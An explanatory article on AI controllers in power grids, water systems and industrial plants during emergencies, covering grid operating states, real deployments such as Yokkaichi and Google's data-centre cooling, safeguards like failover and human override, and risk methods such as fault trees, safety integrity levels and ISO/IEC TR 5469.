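# AI control of power grids, water systems and industrial plants in emergencies: risk models, safeguards and the return of control to human operators

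## What do AI systems control in grids, water systems and plants, and what is an emergency there?

Power grids, water systems and industrial plants run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and turbines. Most of it is conventional. For example, a float switch starts a pump, a governor opens a steam valve, or an operator in a control room changes a setting. But utilities and manufacturers have been adding components that learn from data. Some only forecast or advise, while others change equipment settings without a person approving each change.

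On an ordinary day, a poor setting mostly costs money. In an emergency, people may have minutes, seconds or no time at all to correct it, and conditions may be unlike anything in the system's training data. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether AI should have less authority as a crisis deepens, because some crises unfold too fast for people to act.

### The layers of control

Engineers often describe operational technology with the Purdue Model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the company's business systems at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses this model to show where AI is or could be used. The table follows that guidance but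 adds protective relays at level 1.

| Level | Typical equipment | What AI can do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors; actuators such as valve motors and breakers | Readings from these devices train predictive models and show up abnormal behaviour |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers), remote terminal units, protective relays | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
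| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Models pick out early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production management systems | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and agents support planning; other models look for cyber threats |

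A water tank shows how the levels interact. A sensor measures how full the tank is, and a local controller starts a pump when the water drops below a set point. The supervisory system, which spans levels 2 and 3, collects readings from every tank and pump and displays them in the control room, where an operator can change the set point. The business network holds the electricity contract that makes pumping cheaper at night. An AI system that adjusts the set point to save on electricity changes when the pump runs, even though it doesn't control the pump directly.

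The lower layers are deliberately simple and separate from those above. In *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*, Dy Liacco (1967) advised against letting one central computer take over all the protective relays on a grid, even if engineers solved every practical problem, because the protection of the whole system would then depend on a single scheme. His design, for the utility that supplied Cleveland, had fast local logic at the bottom, a central computer above it that calculated the best settings, and an operator who adjusted both with the computer's help.

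The more recent *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) keeps that structure. It proposes a "protect" layer in each substation that enforces equipment limits at all times, a "control" layer that manages a local area automatically, and an "optimize" layer from which operators direct the rest. In industrial plants, the equivalent of the protect layer is the safety instrumented system, which is separate, simple equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed.

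### Four kinds of AI

*Forecasting* models estimate a future quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the likelihood that a generator will fail. In a fictional example from CISA, a model must detect generator failures 30 days ahead, which gives a maintenance planner plenty of time to question the forecast. But Marot and colleagues note that automatic systems already dispatch power plants using automated forecasts of demand and renewable generation, so an error can change a generator's output before anyone has looked at the forecast.

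An *advisory system* recommends an action, and a human operator accepts or rejects it. The protection this gives depends on whether the operator has time to judge the recommendation. Marot and colleagues suggest that operators might no longer confirm actions where a fast response is needed, "possibly during some emergencies", or where a process has repeatedly produced the expected result. The advisory system then becomes an AI controller, even if its software is unchanged.

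An *AI controller* has a learned component whose output changes equipment or its settings without a person approving each action. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes how one could restore a grid after a blackout. The controller would use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its inputs are the forecast output of renewable plants, the customer demand already reconnected, the charge left in batteries and the spare capacity of generators. Its outputs are how much demand to reconnect next and how much power each generator and battery should supply. Every action must obey the physics of power flow and stay within the limits of the equipment. This research formulation leaves out much of what real restoration involves, such as crews on site and damaged equipment.

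*Language-model agents* combine a large language model, which turns written instructions into text, with software that can carry out actions. CISA places them mostly on business networks. CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies are less categorical about smaller predictive models at the lower levels, though they advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

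### From milliseconds to hours

Different parts of these systems need decisions at very different speeds, and this largely determines what a person can do.

- **Milliseconds: protective relays.** When a tree touches a power line, a relay detects the abnormal current and signals a breaker to open. The whole sequence typically takes around a tenth of a second.
- **Seconds: frequency control.** All the large generators on a grid turn in step. If one disconnects, the others slow slightly and the frequency falls. Governors on the remaining machines respond within seconds by letting in more steam or water.
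- **Minutes: redispatch.** To relieve an overloaded line, operators instruct a power plant on one side of it to produce less and a plant on the other side to produce more.
- **Hours: reservoirs and tanks.** A tank holding 4,000 cubic metres that loses 500 cubic metres an hour more than it receives will run dry in eight hours. Someone can drive to the pumping station.

Dy Liacco argued that the needs for speed and correctness "practically rule out manual action in favor of automation". Nearly sixty years later, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They describe four oversight modes, which divide authority between AI and people in different ways. They reserve the mode with no routine human role partly for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing load within milliseconds, and only with safeguards in place.

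The need for speed is a good reason to automate, but not a reason to use AI in particular. Conventional relays and governors have handled the fastest tasks for decades. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, which matters most when they are actively involved in control. The case for a learned controller therefore requires evidence that it can do something the existing device cannot.

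Automation now does much of the routine work, but people still handle unusual situations and tasks on slower timescales. According to Marot and colleagues, operators in most control rooms study the network before planned outages, do the planned switching by hand and step in for unplanned outages and emergencies.

### Operating states on the grid

Dy Liacco proposed three operating states for power grids, each with its own objective. In the *preventive* state, his name for normal operation, the aim is to supply everyone at the lowest cost. In the *emergency* state, it is to relieve the strain on the grid while supplying as many customers as possible, and cost becomes secondary. In the *restorative* state, after some customers have lost power, it is to reconnect them safely in the shortest time. An AI controller tuned to minimise cost in normal operation therefore has the wrong objective as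 soon as an emergency begins.

*Operating under stress and strain* (Fink and Carlsen, 1978), part of a magazine series on blackouts, defined control objectives for different levels and types of emergency. Engineers usually credit Fink and Carlsen with a scheme of five states: normal, alert, emergency, in extremis and restorative.

European law now also defines five states, with measurable thresholds, in Article 18 of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017). The regulation binds transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage networks. The definitions depend on a list of contingencies, which are failures the operator must plan for, such as the loss of a line or generator.

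- **Normal.** Voltage, power flows and frequency are within limits, reserves are sufficient, and the grid would stay within limits after any listed contingency once the operator had taken remedial action.
- **Alert.** Voltage and flows are still within limits, but the margin has gone. Reserves may have fallen by more than 20% for over 30 minutes with no means of replacing them, frequency may have strayed for too long, or at least one listed contingency would break a limit even after remedial action.
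- **Emergency.** At least one of four things has happened: the grid has broken a security limit; frequency is outside the range for the normal and alert states; the operator has activated part of its defence plan; or essential control-room tools have been unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
- **Blackout.** The operator's area has lost more than half of its demand, or has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes.
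- **Restoration.** The operator, starting from an emergency or a blackout, has begun to carry out its restoration plan.

The alert state is the easiest to overlook because every customer still has power, even though one more failure could now do more harm. Elia's *System State Notifications*, the Belgian grid operator's public notices, cover moves into emergency, blackout and restoration, but not into alert.

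Under the criterion about lost tools, a grid can be in the emergency state even with every line in service if its operators can no longer monitor it properly. The regulation's full text on EUR-Lex lists the relevant tools, which include those for monitoring the grid, switching equipment, communicating with other control rooms and analysing security. If an operator depended on an AI system for one of these functions and had no substitute, the system's failure for half an hour would by itself be an emergency in law.

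### Water systems and plants

Water utilities and process plants have no equivalent of Article 18 that applies across both, but the same progression is recognisable in plainer terms.

The main emergencies in a drinking-water system are loss of pressure and unsafe water. The first can cause the second, because contaminated groundwater can enter a pipe through cracks and joints when pressure falls far enough. A wrong chemical dose can also make water unsafe while pressure stays normal, so customers notice nothing. For drainage, wastewater and dams, the danger is flooding, which happens when more water arrives than pumps, channels or gates can carry away. In all of these cases storage gives operators time, and the emergency becomes serious when the storage is nearly empty or nearly full.

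In an industrial plant, an *upset* is a departure from normal conditions that operators or controllers can still correct, such as a reactor running too hot. A *trip* is the automatic shutdown of one machine or unit when it crosses a limit. An *emergency shutdown* brings all or much of the process to a safe state. Stopping is usually the safe choice in a plant, although an abrupt stop can damage equipment and restarting carries its own dangers. A city cannot make itself safe by switching off its water or electricity, so emergency procedures for grids and water systems differ from those for plants.

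### How an emergency escalates

Emergency escalation is the movement from a safer operating state to a worse one, with less time and fewer options at each step. Grids have become more exposed to it because they are designed with less spare capacity. Balu, Bertram and colleagues recall in their 1992 survey, *On-Line Power System Security Analysis*, that American Electric Power's network lost 14 high-voltage lines and three major switching stations to five tornadoes in 1974 without interrupting supply to customers. They judged that utilities could no longer afford to build so much spare capacity, so active control had to make up for it, which put more responsibility on operators. Marot and colleagues expect margins to narrow further as weather-dependent generation grows.

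In an invented example of thin margins, three identical lines carry 900 megawatts (MW) to a city from a region with spare generation, with 300 MW on each line. Each line can carry 400 MW indefinitely, or 500 MW for 20 minutes before it overheats. The grid is in the normal state.

A storm brings down one line. Relays isolate it in a fraction of a second, and the other two immediately carry 450 MW each. No customer notices. European rules permit this temporary overload as long as the operator has prepared remedial actions that fit within the time allowed. But the grid is now in the alert state, because losing a second line would put all 900 MW on the last one, which can carry at most 500 MW.

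The operators have 20 minutes to adjust transformers, reroute power through other substations, change the flow on direct-current links or redispatch power plants. Shifting 100 MW of generation to the city ends the overload. Shifting 400 MW also secures the grid against another loss, because a single remaining line could then carry the flow for its own 20 minutes. The law requires operators to restore the normal state as soon as possible, and exempts them from the usual security rule while they prepare and carry out the remedy. It also requires a new contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. An operator who runs the analysis only that often could receive the new results with five minutes left, although live measurements would already have shown the overload.

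Suppose the city's power plant needs half an hour to start. When the 20 minutes run out, the flows exceed the limit and the grid is in the emergency state. The realistic option left is to cut off customers using 100 MW. If the operators hesitate and an overheated line sags into a tree, the line's relay opens the breaker. The last line then carries 900 MW, and its protection disconnects it within seconds.

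If the city has no other connection, it has lost 900 MW of supply at once and its frequency falls. Only automatic devices can act in time. Governors on local generators respond first, then relays disconnect blocks of customers. If these do not restore the balance between supply and demand, the generators shut down to avoid damage. If the city accounts for more than half of the operator's demand, the grid is then in the blackout state.

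An advisory system could have helped in the first 20 minutes by finding a combination of remedies that did not depend on the slow power plant, but nobody could have read its recommendation in the last few seconds. Once the blackout has happened, people have more time to act. Crews and operators restart generators, re-energise lines and substations, and reconnect high-priority customers first. This can take hours, and each wrong step can cause another collapse.

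## Where is AI already in control, and with what safeguards?

Companies have let AI directly control equipment at a chemical plant in Japan, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia and several Google data centres. Conventional protection systems can override the AI at all of these sites. The developers report energy savings and steadier operation, but they have not reported a real emergency while the AI was in charge. In the control room of the Dutch electricity grid, AI recommends actions and operators carry them out.

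### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates it from substances with similar boiling points, and the liquid in the column has to stay near a target level. Rain and snow disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automation could not handle these disturbances, so operators set two key valves by hand.

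Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the AI controller, describes how a reinforcement-learning program took over this work. The program sets the valves directly rather than passing a target to a conventional controller. It first learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data. They then compared its choices with live data and with past operating records, including those from periods when something had gone wrong. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa adds that the program was advisory at first, and operators typed its recommended valve settings into the control system themselves.

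The AI controlled the plant directly for 35 days, starting on 17 January 2022. The plant kept its emergency shutdown and fire protection systems, as well as its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

Plant staff say they can stop the AI at any time and return to the normal control system. But that system could never control these valves automatically, so an operator has to set them by hand again, a skill operators no longer practise every day.

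One staff member recalls that operators phoned several times during the trial to ask if they could stop the AI, because they were nervous when it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had an off switch, but some evidently weren't sure they could use it without permission. In a fast-moving upset, a phone call could take up much of the time available.

The plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The model in regular use keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level, and staff hope to reach 2%. All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, and neither mentions an outside check. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the original trial.

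In 2023, Yokogawa said the same AI model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and cited this as evidence of robustness. But it later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If engineers had to revise the model, the year of operation is weaker evidence that it can handle a changed plant.

The controller faced real disturbances from the weather, but the companies do not describe any emergency shutdown while it was running. In a serious upset, the plant's separate safety systems would have to act regardless of what the AI did.

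### Several AI controllers at a gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. The agents use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as the Yokkaichi controller and are not language models. The unit uses a liquid called an amine to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a serious failure could injure people as well as interrupt production.

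The companies introduced the agents in three phases, ending with the core of the process. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, engineers first tested them against a wide range of simulated disturbances and left the plant's interlocks intact. Yokogawa's initial results, published while it was still evaluating the system, show 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, around 5% lower electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. Engineer Live gives the same figures and mentions no independent check.

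Neither account states how many agents there are, how far each can move the equipment, who can switch them off or what takes over when they are off. These details matter even more with several agents than at Yokkaichi, because switching one off changes the conditions the others have to deal with.

The two accounts also differ on how well the AI handles unfamiliar conditions. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle new situations "to a certain extent". Engineer Live leaves out that qualification and says the agents have the robustness that critical energy systems need. Neither account reports a real emergency that tested this ability.

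### Google's data-centre cooling

Google also started with an advisory AI system, which from 2016 recommended cooling settings that data-centre operators could apply or reject. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%.

Google then let the system act directly because operators found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). The system acts only once every five minutes, so speed was not the reason. In each cycle, neural networks in the cloud use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system selects those that should use the least energy within its safety constraints.

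Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. *Continuous monitoring.* Software checks whether the AI's control is violating a safety constraint. The constraints need some margin, because equipment takes time to respond once the software detects a problem.
2. *Automatic failover.* If the AI violates a constraint, the control system moves to a "neutral state" without waiting for a person. Gamble and Gao don't define this state, but servers keep producing heat, so it presumably has to keep cooling them.
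3. *Smooth transfer.* The control system avoids sudden changes during a failover. If the AI were running a pump at half speed and the backup called for nearly full speed, an instant jump could disturb the rest of the cooling system.
4. *Two-layer verification.* Software checks each action against constraints that the operators have defined, and the local control system then checks it against its own. The second check can catch a fault in the cloud software, but not a hazard missing from both sets of constraints.
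5. *Constant communication.* The cloud-based AI stays in contact with the physical equipment. This is also a dependency, because the site needs a safe way to continue if the connection fails.
6. *Uncertainty estimation.* The system calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. This helps only if the estimate is sound, and learned models can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions.
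7. *Backup rules.* When AI control ends, conventional rules at the site take over. Unlike the fallback at Yokkaichi, they can run the process without an operator adjusting it by hand.
8. *Human override.* Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take priority over the AI's.

Gamble and Gao don't report how many failovers or overrides occurred, so it is hard to judge how well the mechanisms worked. They also don't describe an emergency, such as a major equipment failure on a very hot day.

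Google reported that cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline when direct control began, and around 30% more efficient nine months later. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which would also reduce the safety margin.

### A closer test in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar controller in much more detail. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane tested it for three months at each of two sites, a university's cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

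Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, including temperature targets and which equipment to run, within 59 limits on its actions. The building's own control system could alter an action before it reached the equipment, and it could also switch back to Trane's rule-based controller.

The AI and the rule-based controller alternated daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Energy use was 9% lower under the AI at the university and 13% lower at the other site, even though engineers had improved the rule-based controller beforehand. These are the developers' own figures, but the method is stronger than the before-and-after comparisons at Yokkaichi and Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the results as two field experiments, not as evidence of broad, lasting use.

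The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may have used predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the equipment. But Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the data-centre one, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* classes Google's system as reinforcement learning. The distinction matters for safety because a reinforcement-learning controller may try uncertain actions on live equipment to learn from the results, as the controller in the two buildings did.

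Some of the difficulties would be more serious in an emergency. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was close to its maximum and the AI had fewer useful choices. The limits on the AI's actions sometimes conflicted and left it no permitted action, and engineers had to work out with the building managers which limits were necessary.

The training data caused another problem because the rule-based controller had repeated many of the same actions. Models trained on its records often ignored the effect of actions. The researchers found this only by testing how the predictions changed when they changed the proposed action. An AI controller for a grid or a waterworks could have the same weakness if it learned mainly from routine operation.

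Because the two controllers alternated daily, the AI also returned control to the rule-based controller dozens of times, always on a schedule. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results. That was reasonable for measuring energy use, but it leaves out the period that matters most in an emergency handover.

### Water systems

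None of these deployments is at a water utility, although some utilities may have AI controllers. In 2019, Yokogawa tried its algorithm on a training rig in which water flows through three tanks. The algorithm had to control the level in the lowest tank while the rig randomly disturbed the flow. Utilities face a larger version of this problem in managing their tanks and pumps, usually with hours of storage to absorb a mistake.

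Good results from AI control of a distillation column or a cooling plant are weak evidence of how well AI would dose drinking water with chemicals or control sewer gates. A manufacturer can test butadiene before shipping it and hold back a bad batch, but a treatment works supplies water continuously. A standard laboratory test for bacteria takes about a day, so customers may drink badly treated water before the result arrives. Control of sewer gates matters most in extreme storms, which are rare in any record of past operation.

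### Advice in a Dutch control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to help operators prevent overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. Co-author Jan Viebahn works at TenneT and was the lead author of an earlier paper on the tool, so this is partly an insider's view.

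GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead and recommends ways to relieve congestion, mainly by changing how lines connect at substations. It offers several plans and shows how each one balances grid security against the complexity of the steps. It is meant to give operators evidence for and against each option, so that they neither follow the tool blindly nor ignore it.

GridOptions cannot change anything on the grid. Operators choose and carry out every action, and without the tool they would go back to the monitoring and simulation tools they already had. In the earlier example of three lines supplying a city, GridOptions would be most useful hours before the storm, when operators could still rearrange the network. Its first version does not cover the 20 minutes after a line fails.

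Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not report how many overloads the tool has prevented, how often operators follow its plans or how it has performed in an emergency. They also write that the tool still lacks measures of uncertainty, robustness and reliability. They think TenneT should consider giving the AI a larger role only after the present version has proved successful.

Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based on work at TenneT, found that GridOptions still only gave recommendations as of October 2025. Koster also describes operators who face more frequent congestion while searching for information across many separate systems. GridOptions is another separate tool, so in a crisis it could give operators one more screen to check.

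### Trials and plans in 2025 and 2026

Newer projects on the US grid also aim to help operators. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools for wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid, according to an announcement on the trade site AZoM. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, partly to avoid the false statements language models can produce. PNNL will test them in its own control centre, where a mistake cannot cut off customers, and has not yet announced results. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which the PNNL project supports, is funding AI tools that assist operators in real time.

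Offshore energy companies have more ambitious plans. Aker BP intends to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields off Norway, and to run its three platforms from a control room on land. The company eventually wants to start the platforms with one button. But Gerhard Koch, an executive at Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, writes in POWER Magazine that people should keep final authority and that full autonomy remains "a long-term vision".

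Todd Hay, an engineer at PNNL, argues that operators need AI because data centres' electricity demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, too fast for people to respond. He wants tools that turn complex data into information operators can use to make decisions. Such tools could help with a hurricane, which gives operators hours or days to prepare, but automatic devices still have to handle the millisecond swings.

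## How is the risk of an AI controller calculated?

Engineers estimate a plant's risk by multiplying how often something goes wrong by the probability that each protection then fails, which gives the expected number of accidents a year. This works well for pumps, valves and relays, whose failures engineers have counted for decades, but less well for a learned controller, because serious emergencies are too rare to show how often it fails in them. An emergency that makes the controller fail may also weaken the backup protections.

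### From hazards to accidents per year

In a hypothetical chemical reactor that gives off heat, an AI controller sets the flow of cooling water. If the temperature rises too far, an alarm alerts an operator, who should open a backup cooling line. If the temperature keeps rising, a safety instrumented system stops the feed. If that system also fails, the vessel bursts.

The analysis starts with *hazard identification*, often through a hazard and operability study. In this study, a team goes through the design pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with no flow, more flow, less flow or reverse flow. Less flow in the cooling-water pipe, for example, would overheat the reactor.

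A *fault tree* works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Here the event is an upset in which the reactor starts to overheat and the AI does not correct it. Suppose the cooling pump fails 0.2 times a year, an unusually strong feed overwhelms the cooling 0.2 times a year, and the AI chooses a badly wrong setting 0.1 times a year. Any one of these is enough to cause the upset, so their frequencies add up to 0.5 upsets a year.

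An *event tree* works forwards from the upset through the protections. Suppose the operator fails to respond with probability 0.1 and the safety instrumented system fails with probability 0.01:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 accidents a year

That is one accident in 2,000 years. All the numbers for this reactor are illustrative, and they cover only one facility. Failures that spread between systems need other models.

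*Layer of protection analysis* is a simplified event tree that treats each protection as a separate layer. According to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011), a layer counts only if it is independent of the cause of the upset and of the other layers, can stop the accident in time, is kept in working order, and has been proven to achieve the failure probability that the company claims for it. The AI controller does not count as a layer here, because its failure to correct the problem is already part of the upset.

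The figure of 0.1 for the operator is conventional. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats it as typical for a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training can achieve. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, if an alarm and the operator's response to it are together claimed to cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet the same standard. According to Process Improvement Institute, some companies give operators no credit for reducing risk, partly because human error is hard to measure at a particular site.

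### When one emergency weakens several layers

The multiplication is only valid if each probability holds in the emergency that has actually occurred. Suppose the upset that defeats the AI also sets off dozens of other alarms, and the overloaded operator now fails half the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 accidents a year

The plant now expects one accident in 400 years, five times as many as before, although none of its equipment has become less reliable.

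The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, is stricter. It says that an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or who has other demands on their time, is not an independent layer, and that HSE would not accept any credit for them. Without that credit, the result for the reactor is 0.005 accidents a year, or one every 200 years.

The calculation can be wrong even when every average in it is right. Suppose one upset in ten is severe. In a severe upset, the operator fails with probability 0.55 and the safety instrumented system with probability 0.055. In other upsets, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.005. The averages over all upsets are still 0.1 and 0.01, but the plant now has about 0.0016 accidents a year, more than three times the original figure. Over 90% of those accidents happen in severe upsets.

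Shared equipment can raise the risk further. Suppose one upset in 50 starts with a jammed temperature sensor, and the AI, the alarm and the safety instrumented system all rely on that sensor. None of them detects the overheating, so each of these upsets ends in an accident. This common-cause failure adds 0.01 accidents a year, 20 times the original total. HSE recommends physically separate sensors, wiring and logic for different protective systems, and different technologies where one fault could disable several of them. Engineers who add an AI controller to an existing plant therefore need to check which sensors it shares with the protective systems.

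### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards turn these probabilities into requirements. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Both use four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protection that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on its average probability of failure on demand. The instrument maker PR electronics gives these bands, citing IEC 61511:

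| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

If the reactor's owner accepts at most 0.0005 accidents a year and the operator fails one time in ten, the safety instrumented system may fail no more than once in 100 demands, which is the best performance in the SIL 1 band. If the operator fails half the time, the system may fail no more than once in 500 demands, which requires SIL 2.

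For hardware, engineers can estimate the probability without waiting for emergencies. A shut-off valve may stick without anyone noticing until a test reveals it. If a valve sticks an average of λ times a year and staff test it every T years, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. For a valve that sticks 0.02 times a year and is tested annually, that probability is about 0.01. Testing it every six months halves the probability. The estimate works because valves stick more or less at random, at a rate known from large numbers of similar valves.

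HSE also does not allow a company to claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, for a control system unless the company treats that system as safety-related. The rate assumed for the reactor's AI, 0.1 wrong settings a year, is close to that limit. If the company claimed a much lower rate, it would have to apply the safety rules to the AI as well.

### Why learned components strain the method

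The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report repeats IEC 61508's definition of a *systematic failure* as a failure that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can remove.

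Most failures of a learned controller are systematic, unlike those of a valve that wears out. If the controller chooses the wrong cooling flow for a certain set of readings, it will usually do so every time it gets them, so repeating the test reveals nothing new. Adding a second copy of the model doesn't help either, because both copies make the same mistake at the same moment. ISO and IEC suggest combining models from different teams, trained on different data and using different sensors. That makes a shared mistake less likely, but every team's data may lack the same rare event.

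Conventional software also fails systematically. The software company itemis notes that the SIL figures apply to random hardware failures, and argues that systematic faults have no meaningful probability. IEC 61508 addresses systematic faults by requiring stricter development methods at higher SILs. But many of those methods assume that engineers can check the software against a written specification. TR 5469 explains that in machine learning, the choice of training data largely replaces the specification. Engineers cannot trace one behaviour to one requirement, and data added to address one hazard may change how the model handles another.

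The failures also cluster in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained mostly on routine operation can perform poorly in rare but critical situations. Conditions can change after training, too. In *data drift*, the readings no longer resemble the training data, for example because a replacement sensor reads slightly high. In *concept drift*, the readings still resemble the training data, but the right response to them has changed. If the reactor gets a more active catalyst, the same temperature may require more cooling.

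ISO and IEC still see a role for statistics. Even if a model always gives the same output for the same readings, operating conditions vary, so engineers can estimate how often it will be wrong. The estimate holds only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data the model receives in operation, which TR 5469 describes as a key assumption. For routine operation, a company can check this against its own records. For emergencies, it usually has few records to check, so the objection from itemis is much harder to answer.

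### How many emergencies would a test need?

Suppose a controller fails in an emergency with probability *p*, and that emergencies are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.01, engineers need enough successes that a controller with *p* = 0.01 would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving them:

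0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least 299

To support a failure probability below 0.01, the threshold for SIL 2, a controller must handle about 300 emergencies without failure. For 0.001, the threshold for SIL 3, it must handle about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of emergencies required is three divided by the failure probability. A single failure raises the requirement for 0.01 from about 300 to more than 470.

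At 0.5 upsets a year, the reactor would take 600 years to produce 300 emergencies and 6,000 years to produce 3,000. A hundred identical reactors could produce 300 in six years, but the results could be combined only if all the reactors ran the same model and nobody retrained it. ISO and IEC warn that continuous improvement undermines earlier testing because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

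The emergencies also have to be varied. Three hundred pump failures would reveal little about how the controller handles a contaminated feed.

### When simulated emergencies count

Simulation is the only practical way to reach such numbers. Before engineers rely on the results, TR 5469 recommends that they examine the simulation tools in four respects:

- **Fitness for purpose.** The simulation must cover the conditions in question. A model of the reactor at normal temperatures may be useless for overheating.
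- **Capability.** Engineers need to know which faults the simulation can reveal, and how much error they can tolerate in it.
- **Correctness.** The software must calculate its own equations properly and not behave unrealistically when it receives inputs that nobody has tried.
- **Accuracy.** The results must match measurements from the real equipment, first for each part and then for the whole.

A simulated emergency can count towards the 300 if the simulation passes these checks for that kind of emergency. Engineers must also keep the test scenarios out of the training data and choose them so that each kind of emergency appears as often as it does in reality. They may add extra severe cases, since there would otherwise be too few, but must correct for this when they calculate the overall probability.

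Testing the Yokkaichi controller on 3,000 emergencies in the simulator where it was first trained would mainly show how well it had learned the simulator. If the simulated column heated up more slowly than the real one, the controller could pass every test and still react too late at the plant.

Simulation needs some physical testing to back it up because, according to ISO and IEC, hardware delays and cascade effects are difficult to reproduce in software. Engineers can compare the simulation with records of past upsets and with the plant's response to small disturbances they introduce deliberately. Even then, the 95% confidence applies only to the simulated plant. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't correct errors in the simulation.

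### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI tools for designing safety functions. It sorts these uses into levels. The examples in the table come from the invented reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A neural network decides when to stop the feed |
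| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for faults in the safety system's sensors |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that makes automated decisions | An AI tool generates the shutdown logic |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that makes no automated decisions | An AI tool helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The AI controller sets the cooling, which changes how often a shutdown is necessary |
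| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | A model on an isolated computer forecasts energy prices |

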